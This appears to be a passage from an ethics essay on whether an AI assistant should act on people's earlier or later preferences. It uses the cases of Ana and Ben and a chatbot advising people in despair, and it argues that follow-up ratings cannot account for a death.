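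Another safeguard is to ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. If the woman already wanted to become more independent of her sister before she used the chatbot, her later approval isn't simply a result of using it. Ben's directive for his recurring illness had the same advantage. But this test is too strict to apply to every change, because people often come to value things they couldn't have wanted beforehand, as McMahan's reluctant parents did.

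### Applying later judgement to survival

These studies concern matters such as shopping, emotional support and hypothetical choices about other people's kidneys. They show that people's answers can depend on when they are asked, either because they have learned something or because they have changed. They don't show that a later preference should override an earlier one when someone's life is at stake.

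The shopping experiment had a clear right answer because the customer's requirement stayed the same. If a perfect simulation showed Ana what her five bad years would be like, it would correct any false hopes. If she then decided she didn't want to live through those years, that would matter. But if she still wanted to live, her present and later preferences would conflict as before.

Follow-up also works badly when one outcome is death. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people in despair. A year later, 99 of them rate its advice 4 out of 5, and one woman has died after following it. The average of the ratings received is 4, however bad the advice she received was. To include her, the designers would have to choose a score for death themselves, as in Ana's case.

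The evidence gives an assistant some reason to ask again before it treats a wish as settled, especially if acting on the wish would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm. This adds to the case for delaying Ben's decision by a month, during which he can talk to someone who can help him. If he still wants to die after that, the assistant will know that his wish has lasted, but not whether he will be glad in year three or whether that would justify stopping him.
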